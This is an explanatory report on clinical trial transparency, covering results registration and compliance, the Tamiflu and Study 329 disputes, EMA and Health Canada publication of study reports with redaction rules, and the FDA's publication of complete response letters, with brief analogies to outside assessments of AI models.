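| US law of 2007 and rule of 2017 | Registration, summary results, protocol and analysis plan | Results one year after primary completion | Up to two more years if the company is seeking approval | Fines of up to $10,000 a day |
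| EU regulation, applied from 2022 | Protocol, summary results and a lay summary | Results one year after the trial ends | Publication 30 months after the end for early trials in adults | Each country sets its own |

### Did the published results change?

In 2022, Turner and colleagues again studied antidepressants, this time four drugs that the FDA had approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA had reviewed 30 trials of these drugs, with 13,747 patients, and again judged half of the trials positive. All 15 positive trials were published as positive, and seven of the other 15 (47%) were openly published as failures. For the older drugs, the share of such trials openly published as failures had been about one in ten (three of 36 by the 2008 paper's count, four of 37 by the 2022 paper's).

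Six of the remaining trials were never published. The other two were published only in a single article, which pooled their data and used a different method from the FDA's reviews to account for patients who had dropped out. The pooled result was statistically significant. When Turner's team pooled the same two trials using the method in the FDA's reviews, the result was not significant.

The published effect was still too large, at 0.29 compared with 0.24 in the FDA's data. That gap of 0.05 is half the old one, but the effect in the FDA's data was also smaller than before, so relative inflation fell only from about 32% to 21%. A stricter analysis, limited to doses that the FDA had clearly approved, found no inflation. Turner's team also found no selective publication for the two newest drugs, both from 2013.

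Their table also lists the trials' registry numbers, where they exist. None of the six unpublished trials has one. Six of the eight failed trials with a number were reported openly, compared with one of the seven without. This is consistent with registration making failures harder to hide, but the evidence is weak, because five of the six unpublished trials concerned the same drug, vilazodone, and the trials without numbers are probably mostly older ones, from before registration was routine.

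Turner and colleagues think it reasonable to credit the new rules with much of the improvement. But they also note that antidepressants had attracted lawsuits and a great deal of bad publicity, partly because of the team's own earlier paper, so companies might have behaved better with these drugs even without the rules.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), a more famous comparison, covers 55 large heart disease trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute between 1970 and 2012. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later.

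This before-and-after comparison can't easily separate the effect of registration from other changes around 2000. Registration could explain the large drop in successful trials, because researchers who have to name their main outcome in advance can't pick the best of several afterwards. In that case, most of the earlier successes may have been illusions. But heart patients were also getting better routine treatment, which leaves a new drug less room to help, and researchers may have tested the most promising ideas first. The comparison also divides trials by year of publication, at a point five years before the journal editors' rule, and registration spread during the same period as the other changes.

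*Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a review of 120 very large trials, found that only 33 had shown a significant advantage for the treatment on the primary outcome. That makes the 8% less surprising, but trial size doesn't explain the drop from 57%, because Kaplan and Irvin's earlier trials were large too. Registration probably accounts for some of the drop, but 55 trials are too few to show how much.

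The antidepressant study is better evidence on this point, although it found a smaller fall. Unlike Kaplan and Irvin's study, it includes the FDA's verdict on every trial, so it can distinguish a change in the drugs from a change in what people published about them.

### Who obeys the law

Even with compulsory registration, a large share of the results that sponsors must post by law are late or missing. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre found in *The Lancet* in 2020 that only about two in five trials had met the American one-year deadline for posting results, and nearly two in three had posted them at some point. Drug companies did better than universities and hospitals, which casts some doubt on the idea that commercial secrecy is the main problem.

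The figures for 2026 look somewhat better. The FDA (2026) estimated that 29.6% of trials that were very likely covered by the law and past their deadline had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. The campaign group TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026) reports a share of 21.5% from an independent tracking tool. If the tracker counts trials roughly as DeVito and colleagues did, the missing share has fallen from over a third to about a fifth. Both newer figures ignore lateness, so they count results posted three years after the deadline the same as results posted on time.

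The two estimates differ partly because it is hard to tell which trials the law covers without looking closely at each one. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that the FDA did not disclose what period it examined, or how many of the trials concerned drugs and how many concerned devices.

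Europe is doing worse so far. Bruckner, in *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*, describes a study of the first 234 trials whose results were due in CTIS:

- 116 had reported on time (50%),
- 20 had reported late (9%),
- 98 had not made any real results public (42%).

Till Bruckner, who led the study, also founded TranspariMED. These are early figures from a new system, and most of its more than 8,400 relevant trials are unfinished or only recently completed. The rate may therefore improve as sponsors get used to the system.

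The quality of what sponsors uploaded is more worrying. The researchers found 47 documents uploaded as results that left out some of the primary outcomes, the number of participants, or both. In some cases they couldn't tell whether the trial had recruited any patients. Bruckner concludes that regulators never looked inside the files. An automatic check that a document exists would pass all 47. The EMA plans to require results as structured data, which would make an empty report harder to file, but it hasn't announced a date or said whether anyone will check the numbers.

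Still, nobody could have calculated these percentages in 1995. To find the 23 missing antidepressant trials, Turner's team needed FDA reviews, which covered only approved drugs and were sometimes available only on paper, whereas Bruckner's team could start from a public list of trials. Registration shows how many trials should have results. Without that count, outsiders can't tell that a result is missing, just as they can't tell when a developer quietly withdraws from an outside assessment of its AI model.

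### A fine that nobody has paid

American law allows large fines. RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, from a professional society for regulatory staff, puts the maximum at $10,000 a day until the sponsor complies, or about $3.7 million a year for a single trial. The government had collected no fines by 2022, when Turner and colleagues cited an estimate that it could have collected more than $5 billion.

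The procedure is slow. The FDA first sends a *pre-notice* asking the sponsor to correct the problem voluntarily. If that fails, the agency reviews the trial again and may send a formal notice of noncompliance. The sponsor then has 30 days to act before it risks a fine.

FDA rarely issues formal notices. Its *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed eight by July 2026, the first from April 2021. Five went to companies, two to individual doctors and one to a foundation. None went to any of the world's largest drug companies, and the page listed no fines. In October 2026 the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

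Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a student-founded campaign group, formally petitioned the FDA to start imposing fines. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reports that the agency refused, citing its discretion over enforcement, but agreed to publish its pre-notices. The FDA does not publicly track overall compliance. Oxford University's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science does so in *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, which lists overdue trials by name and adds up the fines the government could have imposed.

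A sponsor that ignored the deadline therefore took very little risk. Posting results takes staff time, and for a company with a failed drug it may also mean bad publicity. TranspariMED acknowledges that deliberate concealment is less of a problem at universities, but researchers there gain nothing in their careers from writing up a treatment that didn't work. Many institutions also have hardly any staff to remind researchers to report. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, a survey of American academic centres, found that only 61% of those outside a federally funded research network had a policy on reporting results. They typically had about a quarter of a full-time post to cover both registration and reporting.

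The same companies that leave registry entries blank still send complete files to the FDA when they want approval, because they can't sell the drug otherwise. The journal editors had similar leverage, and registration jumped within months. Sponsors have to post results, however, when they no longer need anything from the person asking. The editors' leverage also works only if they use it, and Turner and colleagues note that many journals that officially support the rule still publish trials that sponsors registered late or not at all.

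Regulators may have ways other than fines to get trial results reported. On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials. TranspariMED believes this was the first time the agency had contacted most of the institutions involved about the law. The FDA used automated emails because they cost far less than reviewing trials one by one. Marty Makary, who then headed the agency, accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results", but in the emails the FDA asked only for voluntary compliance.

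There is some evidence that reminders work. CenterWatch's *EU Seeing Success in Trial Transparency, but Some Nations Holding Back* describes an analysis of six European countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, where regulators had chased sponsors for old results. TranspariMED and the other groups that did the analysis called the outcome "remarkably successful", but they had campaigned for this approach. A reminder from someone without legal powers seems to do less. UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026) reports that after UAEM contacted 39 American sponsors with poor records, their compliance rose by an average of only 2.17% in about three months.

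Reminders probably work best on sponsors that forgot or never knew they had to report, and there seem to be many of those. They are unlikely to sway a company that has decided to hide a bad result, which is the case the law was written for. Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania has urged the FDA to "just drop the hammer" and impose fines. Even a few fines would give other sponsors more reason to report, since they can now see from the FDA's record that it has never fined anyone for failing to do so.

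In Europe it is less clear who would penalize sponsors for missing results. EMA's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026), a reply to health groups that complained about missing results, describes compliance as a shared responsibility. Member states supervise the trials, the European Commission oversees the regulation, and EMA runs the database. The letter promises email reminders, better monitoring and regular public counts of trials with results. It leaves penalties to national regulators, which now have the power to impose them.

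Even if every sponsor complied fully, outsiders would still depend on the sponsors' own summaries. A registry entry gives the average result and the number of adverse events, but not how the trial's doctors decided to classify a patient's collapse as an accidental fall. Readers need the clinical study report for that, and outsiders gained access to such reports only after long disputes over the flu drug Tamiflu and Study 329, a trial of Paxil in teenagers.

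## Who decides what is blacked out when full trial reports are published?

Before the 2009 flu pandemic, the United States alone had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of Roche's flu drug Tamiflu. Its health department expected the drug to save lives and keep people out of hospital. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) traced most of these claims to a 2003 article that pooled ten of Roche's own trials. The FDA knew about the same trials but did not think they showed that Tamiflu prevents complications of flu, and it made Roche say so on the label. The EMA accepted that the drug did prevent them. An outsider needed the clinical study reports to find out which agency was right.

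### Roche's promise

Peter Doshi and his colleagues were updating a review of flu drugs for Cochrane, an international nonprofit that assesses medical evidence. In 2009 Roche offered them data under a contract that would have required them to keep everything they received, and the contract itself, secret. They refused because they could not have told readers what their conclusions were based on.

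That December, after the team had questioned the evidence for Tamiflu in the medical journal *BMJ*, Roche publicly promised to release "full study reports" for the ten trials within days. It sent about 3,200 pages, containing only parts of the reports. Over the next year and a half, it gave one reason after another for not sending the rest. It said that it doubted the team's independence, that the team already had all the detail it needed, and that reviewing such information was a job for regulators. Roche also mentioned patient confidentiality, though that hardly justifies withholding a trial's protocol.

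In 2011 the team asked the EMA instead and got tens of thousands of pages. But the EMA had never received the full reports for at least 15 Tamiflu trials, apparently because it had not asked for them.

Even the incomplete reports changed the team's view of the drug. The team found serious adverse events in trials whose journal articles had reported none, and saw for the first time how many trials there were. They also learned why Roche's researchers had sometimes classified pneumonia as a complication of flu and sometimes as an adverse event. That choice matters a great deal if a drug's main claimed benefit is preventing complications.

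Roche released the full reports in 2013, after a long public campaign. The Cochrane team published its new review the next year. Its main result, as reported in I.M. Matters' *Review of anti-flu drugs find little benefit, side effects* (2014), was that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by an average of 16.8 hours. The reviewers found no good evidence that the drug reduced hospital admissions or severe complications. Other researchers disputed this, according to Nature's *Tamiflu report comes under fire*. Publishing the reports did not settle the argument, but it let both sides argue from the same trials.

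Tamiflu was an unusual case because it was so politically important. Researchers at IQWiG, the German institute that assesses whether new drugs are worth paying for, made a broader comparison. They checked how often different documents gave complete information on 12 basic items, such as how a trial assigned patients to groups and what adverse events occurred. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* reports rates of 90% for clinical study reports, 51% for registry reports and 46% for journal articles.

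### What the study report left out

Study 329, sponsored by a company that is now part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), tested the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) in depressed teenagers. The 2001 journal article on the study called the drug "generally well tolerated and effective" (quoted in Doshi 2015). In 2004, New York's attorney general sued GSK for consumer fraud over how it had reported its trials of Paxil in children.

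In 2015 a team of independent researchers published a new analysis of the trial. They had the clinical study report, and after negotiation GSK also gave them access to about 77,000 pages of case report forms with names removed. They concluded that paroxetine was neither effective nor safe in this trial. They counted 11 patients on paroxetine who had engaged in suicidal or self-harming behaviour, compared with one on placebo, according to IFLScience's *Study antidepressant safety didn't report suicide attempts*. Each group had about 90 patients.

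Part of the difference came from how adverse events were labelled. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* describes how the team reclassified events that the original researchers had given milder labels, such as "mood lability" instead of "suicidality". An outsider with a detailed enough study report might have noticed this. But Retraction Watch's *Re-analysis of controversial Paxil study shows drug ineffective and unsafe for teens* (2015) explains that the team also found adverse events on the case report forms that were missing from the study report's list. Even a complete published copy of the study report would not have revealed those events.

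The reanalysis also has limits. The team worked from the forms of only 34% of the 275 participants, and GSK provided them in a way that made the work much harder than expected. Deciding whether an event was suicidal takes judgement, and lawyers in a class action over Study 329 had paid one of the researchers for expert advice. These are good reasons to let others check the reclassification too.

### How the EMA changed its mind

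The EMA had not always released such documents. In 2007 two researchers at the Nordic Cochrane Centre in Copenhagen, Peter Gøtzsche and Anders Jørgensen, asked it for the study reports and protocols of 15 trials of two anti-obesity drugs, orlistat and rimonabant. The EMA refused, mainly because it thought disclosure would harm the companies' commercial interests.

The researchers complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU bodies. The Ombudsman's staff inspected the documents and found no confidential commercial information (CCI), and the Ombudsman concluded that the refusal was maladministration. The Ombudsman cannot force an EU agency to act, but the EMA reversed its refusal. Mondaq's *Transparency of pre-clinical and clinical trial data in the EU* dates the end of the inquiry to 24 November 2010 and notes that the EMA has since said it does not regard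 clinical trial data as commercially confidential.

The same month, the EMA adopted Policy 0043, which lets anyone request documents the agency holds, including study reports on older drugs. The company can object to the release of particular passages, and the EMA decides whether to release them.

Drug companies challenged this approach in court. PTC Therapeutics sells Translarna, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which eteplirsen also treats. In 2015 another drug company asked the EMA for the report of a Translarna trial. The EMA agreed to release it with some passages blacked out, including the drug's batch numbers and details of PTC's discussions with the FDA. PTC wanted the whole report kept secret and argued that the EMA should presume such reports to be confidential, so that anyone who wanted one would have to justify its release.

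The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, rejected this in January 2020. It ruled that the EMA may use a general presumption of secrecy for some kinds of document but does not have to, and can examine each document on its merits. A company that objects has to explain how releasing a specific passage would harm it, and the harm must be reasonably foreseeable rather than hypothetical. PTC had objected to the report as a whole, which was not enough. The court ruled the same way that day against MSD Animal Health, which had tried to stop the release of toxicology reports on a flea and tick treatment for dogs.

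Seven months earlier, in the food stamps case, the US Supreme Court had made it easier to keep business information secret without proving harm. Charles Seife never got the disputed trial data on eteplirsen, while the EMA could release PTC's report on Translarna, a drug for the same disease. But a sponsor can delay release for years with a lawsuit that it eventually loses. PTC had obtained an order that kept the report closed during the case, so the company that requested it in 2015 had to wait more than four years.

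### A reason for every cut

Releasing reports on request works only if someone knows what to request. In 2014 the EMA adopted Policy 0070, under which it publishes the clinical reports behind its decisions without waiting for a request. It published the first reports in October 2016. The procedure has changed a little since then, and *Clinical data publication* (Quigley, 2024) and the EMA's *Questions and Answers (Q&As) on the External Guidance* (2025) describe the current version. For a new drug, it works as follows.

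1. About four months into the scientific review, the EMA sends the company a list of the documents it expects to publish. The company has 14 days to object to any of them.
2. Within 30 days of the committee's opinion on the drug, the company submits copies with its proposed redactions marked. In a *justification table*, it explains why each commercial cut is necessary. A separate *anonymisation report* sets out how it has protected patients' identities.
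3. The EMA takes up to 84 days to review the package. It accepts or rejects each commercial cut, and the company prepares a final version that follows these decisions.
4. The EMA publishes the reports on a public website within 120 days of the committee's opinion.

A company that still disagrees can go to court. It has to list the page and line of each disputed passage. In the meantime, the EMA publishes the report with those passages blacked out, and it replaces that version once the court has ruled.

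Mondaq's *EMA relaunches Policy 0070 on publication of clinical data* lists three conditions for blacking out commercial information: it must not already be public, it must have some innovative feature, and its release must harm the company without serving the public interest. Suppose the maker of the blood-pressure pill wants to black out a new laboratory method for measuring the drug in blood and the number of patients who fainted at each dose. The company has a fair chance of keeping the method confidential if it can explain what a rival would gain from it, but its request to black out the fainting numbers should fail because readers need them to judge whether the pill is safe. The EMA also refuses to let companies black out whole paragraphs or pages, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2023).

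Companies lost most of these arguments in the first year. The EMA's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018) covers 54 applications. In about half of them the company proposed no commercial cuts at all. The others proposed 454, and the EMA rejected 345, or 76%. It could give more than one reason for each rejection:

| Reason for rejecting a cut | Times given |
|---|---|
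| The company had not justified it well enough | 216 |
| The information was already public | 172 |
| The information had no innovative feature | 61 |
| The public interest favoured disclosure | 57 |
| The justification was irrelevant | 50 |

The second row reflects somewhat poorly on the companies, since they could have checked it with a search engine. The first row is harder to interpret because some of those passages may have contained real secrets that the company explained badly. Still, the EMA put that risk on the company, which knows its own business best.

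In the end the EMA accepted commercial redactions on 134 of 1,308,244 pages, or about one page in 10,000. The most common redactions hid the exact composition of a product, laboratory methods, plans for future development and contracts with suppliers. No category it accepted covered a trial's results on benefits or harms. The passages that Seife never got from the FDA included such results.

The low figure seems to come mostly from who decides and who has to give reasons. A drug company has to persuade the EMA to accept each redaction, whereas Anthropic made the final decision on what to remove from METR's October assessment. But how much each part of the procedure contributed can't be determined from the first-year figures. Companies may also have proposed fewer redactions because they expected to have to defend them.

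The EMA's totals are reassuring, but it does not publish its decisions on individual redactions, and it tells companies to leave the completed justification tables out of the final package. Outsiders therefore can't see the justification for a redaction or check whether the EMA treated two similar ones alike.

Companies can also adapt to publication by keeping confidential information out of their study reports in the first place, as Stephen Bamford of the drug company Janssen advises in Pink Sheet's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA’s Clinical Data Publication Policy*. This does little harm if the information is a supplier's price. It would be more worrying if companies began to write vaguer reports for the regulator because the public might read them. The EMA can demand more detail when it notices a gap, but the Tamiflu case showed that it did not always do so.

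### Black boxes for patients' sake

The one-in-10,000 figure counts only commercial redactions. Companies also black out passages to protect patients, and those redactions removed far more of the information a sceptical reader would want.

A study report usually includes *case narratives*, short accounts of what happened to each patient who died or had a serious adverse event. In the policy's first year, 38 of the 54 applications had narratives about patients whose privacy needed protection. Companies blacked out the narratives completely in 27 of these applications and partly in the other 11. They also removed adverse events throughout the study reports in 11 applications. A reader checking whether the maker of the blood-pressure pill had recorded fainting fits as "accidental falls" would have had little information to use.

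Patients in rare disease trials are especially easy to recognise. If a narrative described a nine-year-old boy with Duchenne muscular dystrophy who broke his leg in Lyon in March, his neighbours would know who he was. Companies fully redacted the narratives in seven of the nine applications for rare diseases.

But the way the EMA divides responsibility probably encouraged companies to black out too much. The agency rules on each commercial redaction, but it only comments on the anonymisation, without formally approving it. The company remains responsible if someone identifies a patient, so it has a strong reason to black out anything doubtful and loses almost nothing if the report becomes less useful. A company could use this to hide a safety problem, though the EMA's figures don't show that any did.

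Companies have better ways to protect patients' identities than blacking out text. They can change "aged 47" to "aged 45 to 50", or replace a date with the number of days since treatment began. They can then estimate the chance that someone could identify a given patient and check that this chance is below a limit, which the EMA recommends setting at 0.09, or about one in eleven. Only four of the 54 applications in the first year used such a calculation. In 2025, 31 of 92 did, and another 17 combined a calculation with a more general judgement of the risk, according to the annexes to the EMA's annual report.

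The EMA has also become stricter about redacting narratives. Under its 2025 guidance, companies may not routinely redact entire narratives, and must explain why if they do so in an exceptional case. Adverse events should normally stay visible in both the narratives and the summary tables.

The industry's warning that readers might identify patients has little support so far. The EMA received no reports of this happening in the first year, but that is weak evidence, because readers promise not to try and someone who succeeded might keep quiet. In the one known failure, a company submitted a file whose black boxes were see-through. A member of the public noticed the next day, and the EMA took the file down within hours and judged the risk to patients negligible.

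Even with perfect anonymisation, Policy 0070 would not have exposed all the problems in Study 329. The EMA planned a second phase to publish data on individual patients but has never begun it. It also does not publish completed case report forms, so the adverse events missing from the study's report would have stayed hidden.

### Who reads the reports

Drug companies' main commercial worry was that a rival could use a copy of a published report to get its own version of a drug approved in another country. *Clinical Trial Data Transparency in the EU* describes this as a theoretical risk. The risk is small inside the EU because a company generally can't rely on a competitor's trial data for the first eight years after approval.

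Competitors read the reports. When the EMA surveyed users of its website in 2017, 62% of the 131 people who replied worked in or for the drug industry. Some were checking how other companies had redacted their documents. Others wanted to monitor competitors, and one gave the purpose as "Competitor review, state of the art information gathering". The pattern is similar for documents that the EMA releases on request. In 2025, drug companies made 336 of the 732 requests, and consultants and lawyers made another 151. Academics made 137, patients and consumers 47, and journalists 11.

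Companies were right that their rivals would be interested in the published reports, but it is much less clear that this hurts them. Learning how a competitor designed a trial or wrote a report may save a company some work, but it isn't the same as copying the drug, and every company gets the same benefit in return. Industry also complied fully in the first year, even for applications it had withdrawn. The strongest evidence of harm would be a company that lost sales because of a published report, but the EMA's survey was not designed to find one.

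The public benefit is hard to measure too. In its first year, the website had 3,641 users, who downloaded documents 80,537 times. Three-quarters of the survey respondents who had looked at the data found them useful. But the survey was voluntary and most respondents were from industry, so this is weak evidence of whether anyone was checking the EMA's conclusions. *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* cites earlier research which found that few published trials had been reanalysed, and that the original researchers had some involvement in most of the reanalyses.

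Publication can still be useful. Doshi and colleagues knew of only three other groups that had based a review mainly on regulatory documents, yet their work changed the debate about a drug on which governments had spent billions. Most reports may never get a careful outside reader, but nobody can tell in advance which ones will need one.

### When the agency ran out of staff

The most serious practical objection to the policy was the amount of work it required. Applications in the first year averaged about 24,000 pages. When the policy began, the EMA expected to publish 4,500 reports a year and had hired no extra staff, according to RAPS's *EMA transparency new clinical reports go live*. The agency soon missed its original deadline of 60 days after the European Commission's decision on a drug.

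Companies had to do more work as well. The European drug industry's trade association, EFPIA, complained that the procedure would add two submissions to each application. Many companies struggled with these at first. The EMA sent back 14 of the 54 initial packages, most often because the company had misnamed its files. It also sent back 19 of the final versions, most often because redactions of personal data were missing or incorrect. These redaction errors are a reason to have someone at the agency check the files, even though it adds to the cost.

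At the end of 2018 the EMA suspended the whole programme. The agency was moving from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit and needed its staff for other work. During the pandemic, it published reports only on COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. The programme resumed in September 2023, at first only for drugs with a new active substance. Since May 2025 it has covered all new drugs, new forms of existing drugs and major new uses, but not generics or other copies.

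The programme now seems to work at scale. The EMA's *Key figures in 2025* reports that the agency published documents from 92 applications that year, about as many as in 2024. The documents came to more than 2.4 million pages.

That leaves a gap of almost five years. In November 2024 Quigley, who runs the programme, proposed publishing reports from the suspension only when someone requests them. Publishing them all in order would take a lot of staff time, and the same staff are needed for new drugs. Publishing on request is a reasonable way to ration effort, but the queue for requests is already long. The EMA closed 475 requests in 2025 and had not started another 421. It refused only 14 of those it closed, so a requester's main problem is the wait.

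Publication stopped during those years because it depended on a policy that the EMA could suspend when it was busy. Nobody had overturned the policy, and the EU's highest court ruled in the agency's favour partway through the suspension.

### Canada puts it in law

In 2014, Canada's drug regulator, Health Canada, gained the power to disclose confidential business information, without the company's consent, to people who work to protect public health. Peter Doshi asked it for unpublished trial reports on Tamiflu, another flu drug and three vaccines against the virus that causes most cervical cancer. Health Canada would provide them only if he signed a confidentiality agreement. He refused, as he had when Roche set much the same condition.

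In *Doshi v. Canada* (2018), the Federal Court set aside Health Canada's demand for confidentiality as unreasonable. The court found that Health Canada had applied a blanket policy without properly considering that Parliament passed the 2014 law partly to make clinical trials more transparent. Health Canada had also given too little weight to Doshi's freedom of expression. Under a confidentiality requirement, a researcher can read trial data and advise the regulator but can't show other researchers that the regulator was wrong.

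Health Canada had already proposed a broader solution, which took effect in March 2019. Under the new regulations, clinical information in an application stops being confidential once Health Canada has made its final decision, with two exceptions. A company can still protect information it did not use to support the application, and descriptions of tests or methods that only it uses. Health Canada reviews proposed redactions much as the EMA does, and also removes information that could identify patients. Unlike Policy 0070, the scheme also covers higher-risk medical devices.

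Because the Canadian rule is in a regulation, officials can't set it aside as easily as the EMA suspended its policy, although they can still fall behind. In a pilot run by the EMA and its Canadian counterpart, one agency reviews the redactions for a drug and both publish the result, which should help with the cost. The United States has nothing comparable. According to *A 10-year update to the principles for clinical trial data sharing*, the FDA leaves sponsors to publish their study reports voluntarily because of the practical difficulty of publishing them itself.

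Both the European and Canadian schemes include drugs that were not approved. If a company withdraws its application in Europe, the EMA still publishes the clinical reports, though the company can ask for a delay if it is applying again. For decades, the US FDA kept secret even the letters explaining its refusals.

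## Should a regulator publish its refusals?

Suppose FDA reviewers find that too many patients fainted on a blood-pressure pill, and inspectors find mould in the factory. The FDA sends the company a complete response letter, which describes each problem that prevents approval, usually with safety, effectiveness or manufacturing. The letter may also recommend a remedy, such as a new trial. The company can then truthfully announce that the FDA wants improvements at the factory, without mentioning the fainting. Until 2025, the FDA would normally have said nothing to correct the impression this gave.

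The FDA kept quiet about its refusals because, under its own regulation, even the existence of an unapproved application is normally secret. *FDA's Evolving Complete Response Letter Disclosure Practices*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that the application, the refusal letter and the letter's contents could all count as confidential commercial information (CCI). A rival who learns of an application can guess when a competing drug will go on sale, and a rival who learns of a refusal knows that the date has slipped. But the FDA released these letters only if it later approved the drug, so the reasons for refusing a drug that never reached the market could stay secret permanently.

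### What companies told the public

FDA researchers could read the secret letters, so they could check what companies said about them. *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (Lurie et al., 2015) covers all 61 applications that first received such a letter from the FDA's drug centre between August 2008 and June 2013. The researchers divided each letter and any press release about it into separate statements, sorted these into 64 narrow subjects, and looked for matches between the letter and the press release.

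| In the FDA's letters | Number | With a match in a press release |
|---|---|---|
| All reasons for refusal | 687 | 93 (14%) |
| Reasons concerning effectiveness | 191 | 30 (16%) |
| Reasons concerning safety | 150 | 22 (15%) |
| Letters calling for a new trial of safety or effectiveness | 32 | 19 (59%) |
| Letters reporting more deaths among treated patients | 7 | 1 (14%) |

Companies issued no press release about 11 of the 61 letters, and for another 13 the press release matched nothing in the letter. So in 24 cases (39%), someone who relied on press releases would have learned none of the FDA's reasons. Few of the 61 refusals were about technicalities, since 87% of the letters cited a problem with safety, effectiveness or both.

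Karst and Torrente (2015), in *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*, objected from the industry's side that the study did not test which reasons were *material*, meaning important enough that investors needed to know them. A letter contained about 11 reasons on average, and some were probably minor. They also noted that companies sometimes told investors more in securities filings than in press releases, as they did for seven of the 33 letters that appeared in both.

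This is a fair objection to the 14% figure, but it explains much less of the last two rows of the table. A new trial can take years, and 13 of the 32 companies that needed one didn't mention it. A difference in deaths can arise by chance, especially in a small trial, but patients and investors would still want to hear about it. Karst and Torrente also saw the study as advocacy by an agency that wanted to publish the letters. The FDA did want that, and since the letters were secret, no outsider could repeat the analysis.

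Companies disclosed even less about applications that the FDA turned away before reviewing them. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, studied 103 such letters. Companies disclosed receiving 16 of them, and disclosed 35 of the FDA's 644 reasons for refusal (5%).

### Fifteen years from proposal to publication

An FDA task force proposed in 2010 that the agency publish both kinds of letter as soon as it sent them. Companies objected, and the FDA did not act on the proposal. Scott Gottlieb, who led the agency during Donald Trump's first term, also favoured publication. According to Bloomberg (2025), Gottlieb gave up the idea after concluding that removing companies' secrets from the letters was not the best use of staff time.

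In July 2025 the FDA, under Commissioner Marty Makary, published more than 200 rejection letters for applications from 2020 to 2024. This was a cautious start, because the agency had since approved all the drugs, and Bloomberg Law's *FDA Will Share Rejection Letters Drugmakers Often Conceal* (2025) reported that many of the letters were already in an FDA database.

The larger change came that September, when the FDA released 89 letters about applications that were still pending or had been withdrawn. It also promised to publish new letters "promptly" after sending them. According to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Makes Good on Promise to Publish CRLs for Unapproved Drugs* (2025), the agency often blacked out material on laboratory and animal findings, product quality and labelling, sometimes whole sections at a time, but generally left problems with the clinical trials visible. If the maker of the blood-pressure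 pill had received one of these letters, outsiders could probably have read about the fainting but not the mould.

On 20 April 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling, acting for a drug company it did not name, filed a *citizen petition*, a formal request that anyone can make to the FDA. The company wanted the FDA to give notice before publishing a letter and allow ten days to contest it. It also argued that publishing letters about unapproved drugs was illegal and should stop at once.

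The FDA stopped publishing the letters that month without announcing it. Outsiders could tell only because expected letters did not appear, such as the one for Sobi's gout drug, which was refused in late June. In early July the health department confirmed to Fierce Biotech, a trade news site, that the FDA had "temporarily paused" publication after the petition. On 10 July the agency posted another batch. Fierce Biotech (2026) counted 14 letters, while BioCentury's *FDA resumes CRL releases, citing 'commitment to transparency'* (2026) counted 16. The department then told Fierce Biotech that the pause was over and that the FDA had used it to improve how it reviews and redacts the letters.

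The agency was also trying to strengthen the policy's legal basis. That spring Makary had asked Congress for explicit power to publish information from the letters. The FDA also planned a rule that would give its head more power to release them and end the presumption that an application's existence is confidential. RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* reports that the rule is on the government's agenda of forthcoming regulations, an early step.

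By December 2026, publication seems to have stopped again. Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, reported the apparent halt on 12 November. The rule was still only a plan at the end of August, and there is no sign that it has taken effect since, so the old regulation appears to stand. Makary resigned in May. His acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, left on 4 December, and Bascom and Cooper (2026), in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*, report that Sara Brenner will replace him. Congress could settle the matter by September 2027, when it is due to renew the law under which drug companies pay fees for FDA reviews.

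### Who gains and who loses

The best argument for publishing refusals is that the public must otherwise rely on the company's own account, which Lurie and colleagues showed leaves out a great deal. Patients deciding whether to join a trial of a similar drug need to know about a safety problem, whether or not the company thinks it material. Investors also seem to favor publication. An analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen described their reaction as "unanimously positive", according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *FDA Pauses Release of New CRL's Following Citizen's Petition* (2026).

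The petitioner replied that the letters can mislead people too. Fierce Pharma's *FDA citizen petition calls on agency to tighten up CRL disclosure practices* describes the concern that a published refusal could cause unjustified worry about a drug the FDA later approves. A letter also gives only the agency's side. After the FDA published its refusal of Capricor's cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, the company complained that the agency had misinterpreted its effectiveness data. But Capricor could say so publicly, and readers could compare its statement with the letter. Under the old policy, only the company could speak about a refusal. A letter's lack of context is therefore a better reason to publish the company's reply alongside it than to withhold both.

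The two sides also disagree about whether rivals should learn from a company's refusal. The FDA argues that companies keep repeating one another's mistakes because nobody shares the lessons of a refusal. The petitioner sees sharing them as free-riding, because one company spends months and a great deal of money finding out what the FDA won't accept, and its competitors get the answer for nothing. Both are probably right that competitors would learn from published refusals. This could discourage innovation, as the petitioner adds, but each company would also learn from everyone else's refusals. And when a company repeats a badly designed trial, some of the burden falls on the patients who volunteered for it.

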